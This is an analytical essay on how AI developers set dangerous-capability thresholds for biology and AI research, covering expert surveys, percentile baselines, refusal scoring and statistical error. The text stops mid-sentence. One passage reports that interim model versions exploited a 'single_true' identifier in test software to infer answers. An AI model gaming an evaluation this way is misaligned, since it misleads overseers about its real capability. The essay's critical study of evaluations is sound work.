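When the assumed human cost rises tenfold, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises 120-fold. The ranking of the two models also reverses at the lowest assumed cost. A threefold error in the human times changes a time horizon only threefold. Comparing at equal cost may be fairer, but the result then depends heavily on a wage and on hours of work that people may not remember well.

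For AI research, equal cost is still the most relevant standard, because a company can choose whether to spend money on researchers or agents. Biology and cybersecurity thresholds concern what an attacker could do with the model. An attacker can run a model for as long as the budget allows and try different instructions, so the developer should test the model under the best conditions it can provide. If the model gets less time or worse tools than an attacker would provide, a low score does not show that the model is below the threshold.

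The experts should work under the conditions of the role the threshold describes, which need not be their best conditions. An expert whom a novice consults about a failed culture might think for a few minutes and look something up. If the panel had a whole day for each question, it would set a threshold that no real adviser could reach, and a model as helpful as a real virologist would fall below it.

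A model's speed matters most in cybersecurity, where defenders may notice an intrusion and shut it down. A model that does eight hours of expert work in one hour leaves them much less time to react than one that takes eight hours, but both have the same time horizon. A threshold for cyberattacks should therefore include the model's speed as well as the time human experts need.

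## Thresholds set by asking experts for a judgement

A developer can also set a threshold without giving anybody the test, by asking experts what score would worry them. OpenAI based its 30 per cent threshold for a test of protein design on what 20 people and its own specialists thought would be a dangerous score. A model that passes it has reached a level that some experts consider alarming, but they may be wrong, since a good biologist is not necessarily a good judge of risk. OpenAI's 31 per cent threshold for virology comes instead from 36 people who answered the questions, and a model that passes it has outscored most of them.

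### OpenAI's tests for the Critical biology threshold

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI suspects that designing new pathogens is an important bottleneck, so it ran three tests of biological design on GPT-5.6.

One test uses adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), small viruses that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. Some changes to the protein shell stop the virus from packaging its DNA. The model receives 5,000 variants of the shell with their measured packaging rates and predicts the rates of another 1,000. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in the right order and close to 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one.

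In the protein-binding test, each problem has five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target, but only one does. The five are very similar, and the structure-prediction program AlphaFold 2 scores them all highly, so the model can't just pick the one with the highest score.

The DNA test has 550 tasks. In each, the model designs a sequence that should bind strongly to a particular transcription factor, a protein that controls how active a gene is. OpenAI compares the design with one from Ledidi, a free design program, and uses other AI models to predict which would bind better.

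| Test | Line | Basis for the line | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | Correlation of 0.600 | Guidance from internal and external experts | 0.529 |
| Protein binding | 30% | Survey of 20 independent experts and staff judgement | 7.6% (four attempts) |
| DNA design | 90% wins over Ledidi | Survey of 20 independent experts and staff judgement | 13.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, fell short of all three thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat any of the models as Critical.

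OpenAI does not publish the 20 experts' fields, the question it asked them or their answers. It also mentions a "preliminary survey of independent biosecurity experts" but does not make clear whether this was the same survey. It calls the 0.600 line preliminary and does not say how many people advised on it.

The spread of the experts' answers would show how uncertain the thresholds are. Suppose 20 experts gave an average answer of 30 per cent for the protein test, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error would be 20/√20, or 4.5 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 21 to 39 per cent. But if ten experts said 10 per cent and ten said 50, the figures would be almost the same, even though no expert gave an answer close to the 30 per cent threshold.

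Sol's 7.6 per cent is below the figures that both camps favoured, so disagreement among the experts probably would not have changed that result. The AAV result is less certain, because Sol was only 0.071 short of the threshold and an adviser who favoured 0.500 would have said that the model had crossed it.

Experts also need to know how a developer scores a test before they can judge what a score means. OpenAI reports this test as "pass@4", which normally means that a model succeeds if any of four attempts is right. OpenAI did not tell the model how many of the five proteins bind. If the model must mark exactly the right set out of 32 possible ones, random marking succeeds about 3 per cent of the time in one attempt and 12 per cent in four independent attempts. If OpenAI had told the model that exactly one protein binds, a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time in one attempt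 and 59 per cent in four.

Guessing would therefore score well below the 30 per cent line on average if a model has no information about the number of binders, but well above it if the model has that number. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some interim versions of its models had inferred the number from an identifier in the test software that included the phrase "single_true", so they could have crossed the line without any knowledge of biology.

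### How the lines changed during 2026

In its April card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI set the protein threshold at 50 per cent and the DNA threshold at 80 per cent, and cited no survey for either. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biological research, still used a protein threshold of 50 per cent in June. By July the protein threshold had fallen to 30 per cent, while the DNA threshold had risen to 90 per cent. No model's status changed, because the best published scores were far below both the old and new thresholds.

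OpenAI gave the same argument for setting the protein threshold at 50 per cent and at 30 per cent. It expects a qualitative change in capability only when the success rate at each step is fairly high, because biological projects have many steps, errors compound, and one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. A project that needs five independent steps to succeed has about a 3 per cent chance of success if each step works 50 per cent of the time, and 0.2 per cent if each works 30 per cent of the time. The argument is a reason to avoid a very low threshold, but it doesn't justify choosing 30 per cent over 50, and if anything favours 50. The difference between the two figures presumably came from the survey, which is a good reason to publish the answers.

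OpenAI retired both tests in September, partly because of the leaked identifier. A more fundamental problem with the DNA test was that a strong model might score well by exploiting the mistakes of the AI models that judged the designs. OpenAI kept the AAV test, with its threshold still at 0.600, and added three tests based on unpublished laboratory results. Internal discussions and a survey of 14 external experts informed the new thresholds.

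| What the model predicts | Line | Best GPT-6 Astra result |
|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect the function of SHP2, a human protein | R² of 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Whether three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through the receptors of various mammals | Composite score of 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together | Log-loss of 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

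R² is the share of variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. Log-loss is lower when a forecast gave a higher probability to what happened, so lower is better. The results include those from a version of Astra that OpenAI trained not to refuse requests.

OpenAI acknowledges that setting a threshold is difficult for each of the new tests. One difficulty is that the units are hard to interpret. If the log-loss uses natural logarithms and is averaged over mutations, a score of 9.40 means that the model typically gave the mutations that occurred a probability of about one in 12,000. Astra's 12.58 corresponds to about one in 290,000. Few virologists can have a sense of which level of accuracy would help somebody design a pathogen. OpenAI calculated a reference score for this test from mutations that recurred in other experimental lines, which at least gave the experts something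 to compare with. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) listed the same three tests and the AAV test again in October.

### Thresholds phrased as a job

A threshold such as "mid-career research engineer" is hard to turn into a test because short tasks leave out much of the job. A researcher has to choose what to work on, notice when a colleague's result looks wrong, and remember which ideas failed three months ago. Comparisons such as TasteVal measure some of these skills on fixed problems, but somebody still has to judge whether a model could do the rest.

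These judgements now apply to existing models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated its newest model High for AI self-improvement, the level at which its 2025 framework compares a model to such an engineer.

Anthropic included a staff survey on model use in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and another staff survey in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, both alongside several sets of AI research tasks. By February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. A survey of 16 employees then became the main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research.

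METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest public account of that survey. Anthropic gave METR the questions and told it about later conversations with respondents. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it.

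Anthropic used the entry-level job to rule out full automation of research, since a model that cannot replace a junior researcher presumably cannot do everything that a research organisation does. METR accepts that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but objects that a model could be dangerous well before that point. For example, progress could speed up enormously if AI systems ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction.

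### What 16 answers could establish

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40 per cent or one in a thousand. METR considers this a significant flaw, because Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low. It recommends including an option such as "<1% chance", or letting respondents write in any percentage.

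Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, although Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement.

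| Stage | "Unlikely" (<50%) | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Checking surprising answers is sensible, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If two of the other 11 had misread the question as being about a senior researcher, nobody would have found out. The procedure therefore corrects only errors that overstate risk. People may also find it harder to defend an alarming answer to a colleague than to tick a box. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic applied strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

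The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter level of safeguards at stake, and told respondents that it was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The table containing the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this could have nudged people towards saying the model was less capable.

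Sampling error is large with so few people. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the five initial dissenters would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 59 per cent for the share of all researchers who disagreed. Even if all 16 had agreed, one in five of all researchers could still have disagreed.

Those ranges also describe only what the staff believe, and the staff could all be wrong, for instance if they had used the model for just a few days. METR is sceptical that people judge AI's effects on productivity accurately, based on its randomised trials with programmers. The staff also have an interest in their company's success, which depends partly on releasing models.

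METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of science. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

### How examiners set pass marks

Examining bodies have long used expert judgement to set pass marks, and they routinely calculate how much the judges disagree. In the Angoff method, one of the most common procedures, each judge estimates the chance that a candidate who only just deserves to pass would answer each question correctly.

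Ricker explains that a judge's pass mark is the sum of that judge's estimates for all the questions, and the test's pass mark is the average of the judges' pass marks. Here is an invented example with four judges and five questions.

| Judge | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Pass mark out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
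| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

The four judges' pass marks average 3.25 questions, or 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.65 of a question, or about 13 percentage points. The standard deviation measures how much individual judges differ, although Ricker calls it the standard error of the pass mark. Dividing it by √4 gives about 6.5 points, which estimates how much the average would vary between panels of four.

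With only four judges, the 95 per cent interval runs from 44 to 86 per cent. Twenty judges whose estimates had the same spread would narrow it to between 59 and 71 per cent. The calculation assumes that the judges work independently. If they discuss their estimates first, as many panels do, they may agree more closely without being more accurate.

A developer could adapt this method to a test of separate questions. The borderline candidate would be a model just capable enough to give dangerous help, and each expert would estimate its chance of answering each question correctly. This is more work than naming one worrying score, but it makes the experts read the questions and shows where they disagree. The method would not suit the AAV test, which produces a single correlation from 1,000 predictions.

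Examiners can compare judges' estimates with real candidates' results. If Judge A expects borderline candidates to get the first question right 90 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of strong candidates do, Judge A has misjudged the question. AI developers cannot make the same check because no model is known to be exactly at the Critical threshold. They could still ask their experts to predict the scores of existing models and design programs, and give less weight to experts whose predictions are badly wrong.

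Specialists in testing disagree about whether a pass mark estimates a true value. *Intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol et al.) treats a panel's pass mark as a true pass mark plus error. Others deny that a true pass mark exists and regard the panel's pass mark as a decision, which is sound if the panel followed a reasonable procedure. Different procedures give different pass marks for the same examination.

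Both views apply to capability thresholds. Whether a model with a given score would make an attack easier is a question of fact, even if nobody can safely run the experiment that would answer it. Biologists have no special authority to decide how much easier an attack has to become before a company must act, because that is a question of values.

### Where nobody can take the test

Sometimes a measured human baseline would not be useful. No virologist can rank 1,000 variants of a viral shell by eye. An expert would write a program to do it, so the baseline would mostly reflect that program and its data. Other software is therefore the natural comparison. A simple method based on a protein language model (a system trained on protein sequences) scores 0.288 on the adeno-associated virus (AAV) test.

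A software baseline still doesn't show how much better a model has to be before it is dangerous. Suppose that predictions and true packaging rates both follow bell curves, and a researcher makes only the variant that the model ranks highest out of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.288, that variant would on average be about 1.0 standard deviation better than a typical one. With Sol's correlation of 0.529 it would be about 1.8 standard deviations better, and at the threshold of 0.600 about 2.0. The benefit grows steadily with the correlation and doesn't jump at 0.600, so where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement.

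Measured baselines also involve judgement, such as the choice of the 80th percentile over the median, but another team can recruit a new panel and check what score its 80th-percentile expert gets. A threshold based on expert opinion is harder to check, and outsiders cannot check it at all if the developer publishes neither the question nor the experts' answers.

Without a threshold based on expert judgement, an evaluation often has no threshold at all. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of genetic work. OpenAI writes that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for this exercise. A preliminary threshold from a dozen experts would at least commit the company to a standard before it sees the next model's score.

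Experts can also judge a model directly. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI invited two leading specialists in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without the usual restrictions. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. This method tests open-ended creativity, which the prediction tests miss, and leading specialists may be the best people to recognise a dangerous idea. But two opinions give almost no information about how other experts would judge the same answers, and OpenAI cannot safely publish the details for others to check.

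Expert judgements are most useful when they can later be checked against what happened. Anthropic's question had a three-month deadline, so if the employees had given percentages, the company could have scored their forecasts that summer and learned whose opinion to trust about the next model. In biology, OpenAI could similarly ask its experts how many fewer variants a laboratory would need to make with a model's help, then test their estimates by running the experiment on a harmless virus.

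## How the choice of baseline moves a model across the line

In July 2026, the best GPT-5.6 scores passed three of OpenAI's four lines for the High biology threshold. The same scores would have passed all four if OpenAI had compared them with the median expert on every test. Only the result on ProtocolQA Open-Ended would change, where the best model was almost level with the median scientist.

### GPT-5.6 under three kinds of baseline

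OpenAI tested the three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, and compared the highest score on each test with the line. Terra had the highest score on the tacit-knowledge test and Sol on the other three. The table compares those scores with the baselines OpenAI has published in its system cards.

| Test | Best score | Typical expert (median or mean) | 80th-percentile expert | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
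| Virology | 55.5% | 22.1%, passed | 31%, passed | Not published |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 43.5% | 42%, passed | 54%, missed | 54% or 57%, missed |
| Tacit knowledge | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct | 57%, passed | 63%, passed | 80%, passed |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.0% | Not published, but at most 36.4%, passed | 36.4%, passed | Not published |
| Tests passed | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

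OpenAI has not published the 12 experts' median score on TroubleshootingBench. But the median cannot be higher than the 80th percentile of the same scores, so Sol would pass that test with either as the baseline.

Sol answered 47 of ProtocolQA's 108 questions correctly, a score of 43.5 per cent. The median scientist got about 45 right, and reaching OpenAI's line of 54 per cent takes about 58. Sol was therefore about two questions above the median and 11 below OpenAI's line. That lead over the median is weak evidence that Sol is better than a typical scientist at finding errors in protocols, but Sol would pass if the line were set at the median.

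OpenAI called the 54 per cent figure a consensus score until March and an 80th percentile from July, so the panel's real 80th percentile might be lower than 54 per cent. Sol's score is probably still below it, whichever label is right. If all 19 scientists were equally good, luck alone would give their scores on the 108 questions a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, which would put the 80th percentile at about 46 per cent. That figure would be slightly lower if some questions were much harder than others, and higher if the scientists differed in ability, as they surely did.

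The virology result is much more secure. Sol's 55.5 per cent is about three standard deviations above the experts' average, if the standard deviation is roughly 11 points. SecureBio reported that the previous model, GPT-5.5, exceeded all expert scores on its tests of biological knowledge. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol scored higher than any earlier model on three of the four such tests. Sol would therefore probably have passed even if OpenAI had set the virology line at the best individual expert's score.

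Setting the line by consensus might reverse the virology result, because a virologist gets credit for a question only by judging every statement in it correctly. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80.6 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.806⁷, or about 22 per cent, which matches the panel's average. If three such virologists vote on each statement and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time on each statement and 48 per cent of the time on all seven. Five virologists would get all seven right 68 per cent of the time, well above Sol's score of 55.5 per cent. Real virologists share many of their mistakes, so a real committee would gain less from voting and could score above or below Sol.

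Better conditions for the experts could also raise the lines. The 80th-percentile score on the virology test would have to rise by nearly four fifths, from 31 to 55.5 per cent, before Sol failed to pass it. On TroubleshootingBench, a rise of about a third would be enough. OpenAI's July card does not give that panel's time limit or pay. An improvement of a third is large, but conceivable if the experts were hurrying through 156 questions. The TroubleshootingBench result is therefore more robust to a change of statistic than to a change in how OpenAI tested the experts.

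OpenAI doesn't state how many of the four tests a model has to pass to count as High, and whether the ProtocolQA result matters depends on that number. If two are enough, GPT-5.6 counts as High whether the ProtocolQA baseline is the median or the 80th percentile. If all four are required, the choice between those baselines decides the outcome. In July, OpenAI considered three passes sufficient.

### Refusals counted as correct answers

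The tacit-knowledge result depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. A safety-trained model refuses some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal normally earns no credit even if the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore also reports a score for this test that counts every refusal and every cautious, incomplete answer as correct. This is the highest score the model could have achieved if it had answered every question fully.

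GPT-5.4 scored 65 per cent on the tacit-knowledge test without this adjustment and 83.8 per cent with it, which moved it across the 80 per cent line. OpenAI found a larger difference for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right (63.3 per cent), and counting its refusals as correct raises the total to 54 (90 per cent).

A middle estimate assumes that a model would have been as accurate on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. Astra lost 16 questions to refusals and got 38 of the other 44 right, which is 86 per cent. GPT-5.4 lost 18.8 per cent of the test to refusals and got 65 per cent of the whole test right, so its estimate is 65 divided by 81.2, or almost exactly 80 per cent.

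| Model | Refusals counted as wrong | Refused questions as accurate as the rest | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 80% | 83.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% |

Astra would reach the line with correct answers to only ten of the 16 lost questions, so it is probably capable of passing. GPT-5.4 could fall on either side of the line. The middle estimate is uncertain because models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

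Refusals would have mattered less if OpenAI had used the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63 per cent as the line. GPT-5.4 passes that line even if every refusal is counted as wrong. Astra is practically level with the line, since 38 correct answers out of 60 rounds to 63 per cent.

OpenAI could avoid most of this guesswork by giving the test to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it trains to answer even unsafe requests. It gave ProtocolQA to a helpful-only o3 in 2025, and it used a helpful-only Astra for the new tests of the Critical threshold. A score measured this way would be more informative than an upper limit, especially for a model as close to the line as GPT-5.4. The score would still be imperfect, because the additional training could change other abilities.

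### How the lines changed between system cards

Since April 2025, OpenAI has changed the ProtocolQA label, how it presents the virology test, and what it compares the models with.

| System card | Virology | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Tacit knowledge | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 40% (average, one answer per question) | 42% (median) and 54% (consensus) | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) | Not listed |
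| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Same | Same | Same | Not listed |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 22.1% (median, all true statements required) | 54% (consensus) | 80% (consensus) | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 31% (estimated 80th percentile) | 54% (80th percentile) | 80% (consensus) | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Same | Same | Same | Same |

In 2025, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which a person or model chose a single answer to each question. The average person scored 40 per cent, and every model OpenAI tested scored higher, including the older GPT-4o. A threshold at 40 per cent could not separate the new models from ones that OpenAI already considered safe to release without High safeguards.

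By March 2026, OpenAI was using the harder format, which gives no partial credit. The 40 and 22.1 per cent figures describe how people do on different tasks, so the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI had lowered its standard. The next change, from 22.1 to 31 per cent, did raise the standard, because the format stayed the same and the comparison moved from a typical virologist to a strong one.

A model that scored 25 per cent would have beaten the baseline in March but fallen below it in July. No recent flagship model scores near that range, so the higher baseline did not affect their results. It could matter for a small or specialised model that OpenAI hoped to release with lighter safeguards.

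OpenAI also changed how it labels the figures. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), only the TroubleshootingBench figure is an "indicative threshold", and the others are expert baselines. By July, OpenAI called all four "indicative thresholds" and counted how many the models had passed. The consistent wording is an improvement because readers can now see which comparison OpenAI considers important. In the 2025 cards, OpenAI gave two expert baselines each for ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge test but did not say which one a model had to beat.

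OpenAI also stopped mentioning some of the lower baselines. The 42 per cent median for ProtocolQA and the 63 per cent figure for tacit knowledge appear in both 2025 cards but not in the descriptions of those tests in the three 2026 cards. Someone reading only the July card would learn that GPT-5.6 had missed the ProtocolQA line, but not that Sol had scored slightly above the median scientist. OpenAI could fix this by printing the median, the 80th percentile and the consensus for each test in every card.

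### o3 and ChatGPT agent in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below the High threshold for biology. Three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High. The agent belongs to the same family as o3 and can also browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. Comparisons with the expert panels do not explain why o3 and the agent were classified differently.

| | o3, April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
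|---|---|---|
| Virology, average 40% | Above | Above, but no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA, median 42% | Above (43%, strongest version) | Below |
| ProtocolQA, consensus 54% | Below | Below |
| Tacit knowledge, 80th percentile 63% | Above | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, consensus 80% | Below | Below |
| OpenAI's decision | Below High | Treated as High |
| OpenAI's stated reason | On the cusp of meaningful help for novices, but not there yet | Precaution, after a series of small improvements |

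ChatGPT agent does not pass any test that o3 failed, whichever of these baselines is used. Measured against the typical expert, the strongest version of o3 would have passed all three tests in April, and the agent would have passed only two in July. Measured against the consensus, both would have failed ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge test. These comparisons alone would have given no reason to classify the agent more strictly than o3.

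The result that favours o3 is fragile. Its score of 43 per cent is only about one correct answer above the median on 108 questions. The score also came from a helpful-only version with web access, so there is a risk of contamination. This happens when the model finds an answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the same version of o3 scored lower after further efforts to remove contamination. All the models in the new comparison, including o3, were below the median.

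OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for treating the agent as High. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could push a model over it even if each one looked minor. This is a reasonable argument for caution, particularly when the tests are too imprecise to detect a small improvement. It also means the decision did not depend on whether the agent had crossed the threshold since April.

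SecureBio's tests gave some evidence that the agent was more capable. The agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that required little searching, and better on tasks that required combining several sources. It answered four of ten very difficult biology questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. An equally capable model with different strengths would probably also have beaten o3 on them, so the gap overstates the difference in general ability. The questions still suited SecureBio's purpose, which was to find out whether web research let the agent answer questions that o3 could not.

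OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each. On questions of knowledge and troubleshooting, they rated its average performance as equivalent to a subject matter expert's. It did worse on tasks that required tool use. The experts thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience, but it also gave wrong details that could set them back by months.

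The experts' ratings are more relevant to the High threshold than a ProtocolQA score, because they include a judgement of how much the model would help users of different skill levels. However, they come from only seven people, who had no untrained users to observe. Their impressions help explain why OpenAI was worried, but cannot show exactly when its models became useful enough to novices to count as High.

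Under the framework, a High rating for o3 would have required a Safeguards Report, an internal document on whether the protections are sufficient. OpenAI said it had put significant biological safeguards on o3 anyway, so the classification made less difference to actual protection than a reader might expect from the labels.

ChatGPT agent also set a precedent. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and described GPT-5.4 as a continuation of the same approach. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for biological research, also met the High threshold. Once a company has classified one flagship model as High, it would need a good reason to classify a stronger successor lower. The lines now matter most for smaller models, whose abilities may be well below the flagship's. Terra and Luna were part of the first release in which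 OpenAI rated the smaller members of a model family High.

### GPT-6 Astra and the lines still in use

In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against the same four lines, three of which still rested on the same panels of 36, 19 and 12 experts. OpenAI reported two scores for each test, one counting refusals as wrong and one counting them as correct, so readers can see how the choice of baseline and the scoring of refusals each affect the result.

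| Test | OpenAI's line | Refusals wrong | Refusals correct | What could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | Perhaps a consensus line |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | A median line, with refusals counted as correct |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | Counting refusals as wrong |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | No published baseline |

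OpenAI counted refusals as correct and found that Astra had passed three of the four tests. If it had counted them as wrong, Astra would have passed two. Using the median expert as the standard adds one test in each case, so Astra passes all four when refusals count as correct and three when they count as wrong.

Astra scores above every published baseline on the virology test and above the only baseline OpenAI has published for TroubleshootingBench, however OpenAI treats refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra is clearly above the typical expert, who scored 57 per cent, but not clearly above the consensus score. On ProtocolQA, Astra is below the 80th percentile under either treatment of refusals, but whether it is above the median depends on which treatment is used.

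Scores on ProtocolQA have hardly changed in more than a year. The strongest version of o3 got 43 per cent in April 2025, before OpenAI removed more contamination, and Astra got 41.4 and 45.4 per cent 17 months later. Models improved greatly at many other tasks over the same period. They may be persistently weak at finding the one planted error in a protocol, or they may suggest sensible fixes that differ from the answer the graders expect. The graders could check this by asking scientists to review a sample of the answers that OpenAI marked as wrong. If many of those answers would have worked in the laboratory, the scores understate the models' ability, although the experts' scores might rise too.

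The virology test was cut from 350 questions in July to 322 in September, which probably matters little. The experts' average of 22.1 per cent may have come from the larger set. If so, their average on the smaller set would be 24 per cent if they had got all 28 of the removed questions wrong, and about 20 per cent if they had got half of them right. Neither change would affect Astra's result.

For a threshold tied to the tools of 2021, an older panel may be a better reference than a new one, because its experts worked before AI assistants became common. The 19 scientists who set the ProtocolQA baseline had taken the test by December 2024, when OpenAI first published their median. A new panel would still help measure how much the line varies.

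OpenAI may retire the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because of saturation. Saturation is plausible on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra may be able to answer as many as 54 of the 60 questions. It is more surprising on TroubleshootingBench, where the best GPT-5.6 score was only 48 per cent. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.5 scored higher than its successor on both tests and thought the difference could be noise. Perhaps many of the remaining TroubleshootingBench questions are ambiguous or have doubtful answers, in which case 48 per cent could be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

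If OpenAI retired both tests without replacing them, only the virology test and ProtocolQA would remain for the High threshold. Astra passes one of those two with OpenAI's current lines and both with median lines, provided that refusals count as correct. The choice of statistic on ProtocolQA would then determine one of the two remaining test results, even though the median and the current line come from the same 19 scientists.

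## Including the experts' error in the comparison

OpenAI's best GPT-5.6 score on TroubleshootingBench was 48 per cent, 11.6 points above the line of 36.4 per cent set by 12 experts. Both numbers are uncertain, because the model might have scored differently on another run or with other questions, and a different 12 experts would have produced a different line. To judge whether the model is ahead, a developer needs to know the uncertainty of the difference between the two numbers.

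### Adding up the errors on both sides

Suppose *n* experts and a model answer the same *Q* questions, and the developer runs the model *R* times. The developer then subtracts the experts' average score from the model's. If the experts and the questions are random samples, the variance of that difference is

*S*²/*n* + *V*/*Q* + *W*/(*QR*)

The first term comes from the choice of experts, and *S* is the standard deviation of their scores. The second comes from the choice of questions, and *V* is the variance across questions of the gap between the model's chance of success and the experts'. The last comes from the model's inconsistency, and *W* is the average variance of its result when it answers the same question repeatedly.

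People are inconsistent too. The same person may assess identical medical images differently on different occasions (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*). Experts usually take a test only once, so their inconsistency is included in *S* and has no separate term.

Shared questions link the two scores. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, the model and the experts both score lower, and the gap between them changes less than either score does. In symbols,

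*V* = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*

where *a* and *b* are the standard deviations, across questions, of the model's and the experts' success rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The more the model and the experts struggle with the same questions, the smaller *V* becomes. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the last part would disappear and the difference would be less certain.

The experts also answer the same questions as one another, so an unrepresentative sample of questions affects the whole panel. Recruiting more experts does not average out this error, which is why *n* does not appear in the second term.

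In an invented example, twelve experts average 40 per cent on a 150-question test, and their scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, like the virologists'. A model averages 48 per cent over four runs. Across questions, the standard deviation of the success rate is 40 points for the model and 25 points for the experts, and the two rates have a correlation of 0.4.

| Source of variance (in squared points) | Baseline treated as exact | Experts' error included |
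|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | 0 | 10.1 |
| Choice of questions | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| Model runs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12.2 | 21.1 |
| Standard error of the lead | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 95% interval for the 8-point lead | 1 to 15 points | −1 to 17 points |

The model is clearly ahead when the baseline is fixed at 40 per cent, but once the calculation includes the experts' error, the data are also compatible with a model slightly worse than the average expert. A developer who counted only the variation between runs would get an interval from about 6 to 10 points, which is much too narrow.

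Percentile lines are even less certain. If TroubleshootingBench had the same spreads and correlation as this example, the 95 per cent interval for the model's 11.6-point lead would run from about zero to 23 points. The real interval could be narrower or wider, and outsiders cannot calculate it without the experts' individual scores and the results for each question.

### How medical researchers compare AI with radiologists

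Researchers in medical imaging have dealt with this problem for decades. When they test whether one kind of scan leads to better diagnoses than another, the result depends on which doctors interpret the scans and which patients were scanned. In a multireader multicase study, several doctors (readers) interpret scans from many patients (cases).

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion rating to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

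Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain the standard method of analysis, which Obuchowski and Rockette proposed. It describes the estimated AUC of reader *j* with scan type *i* as

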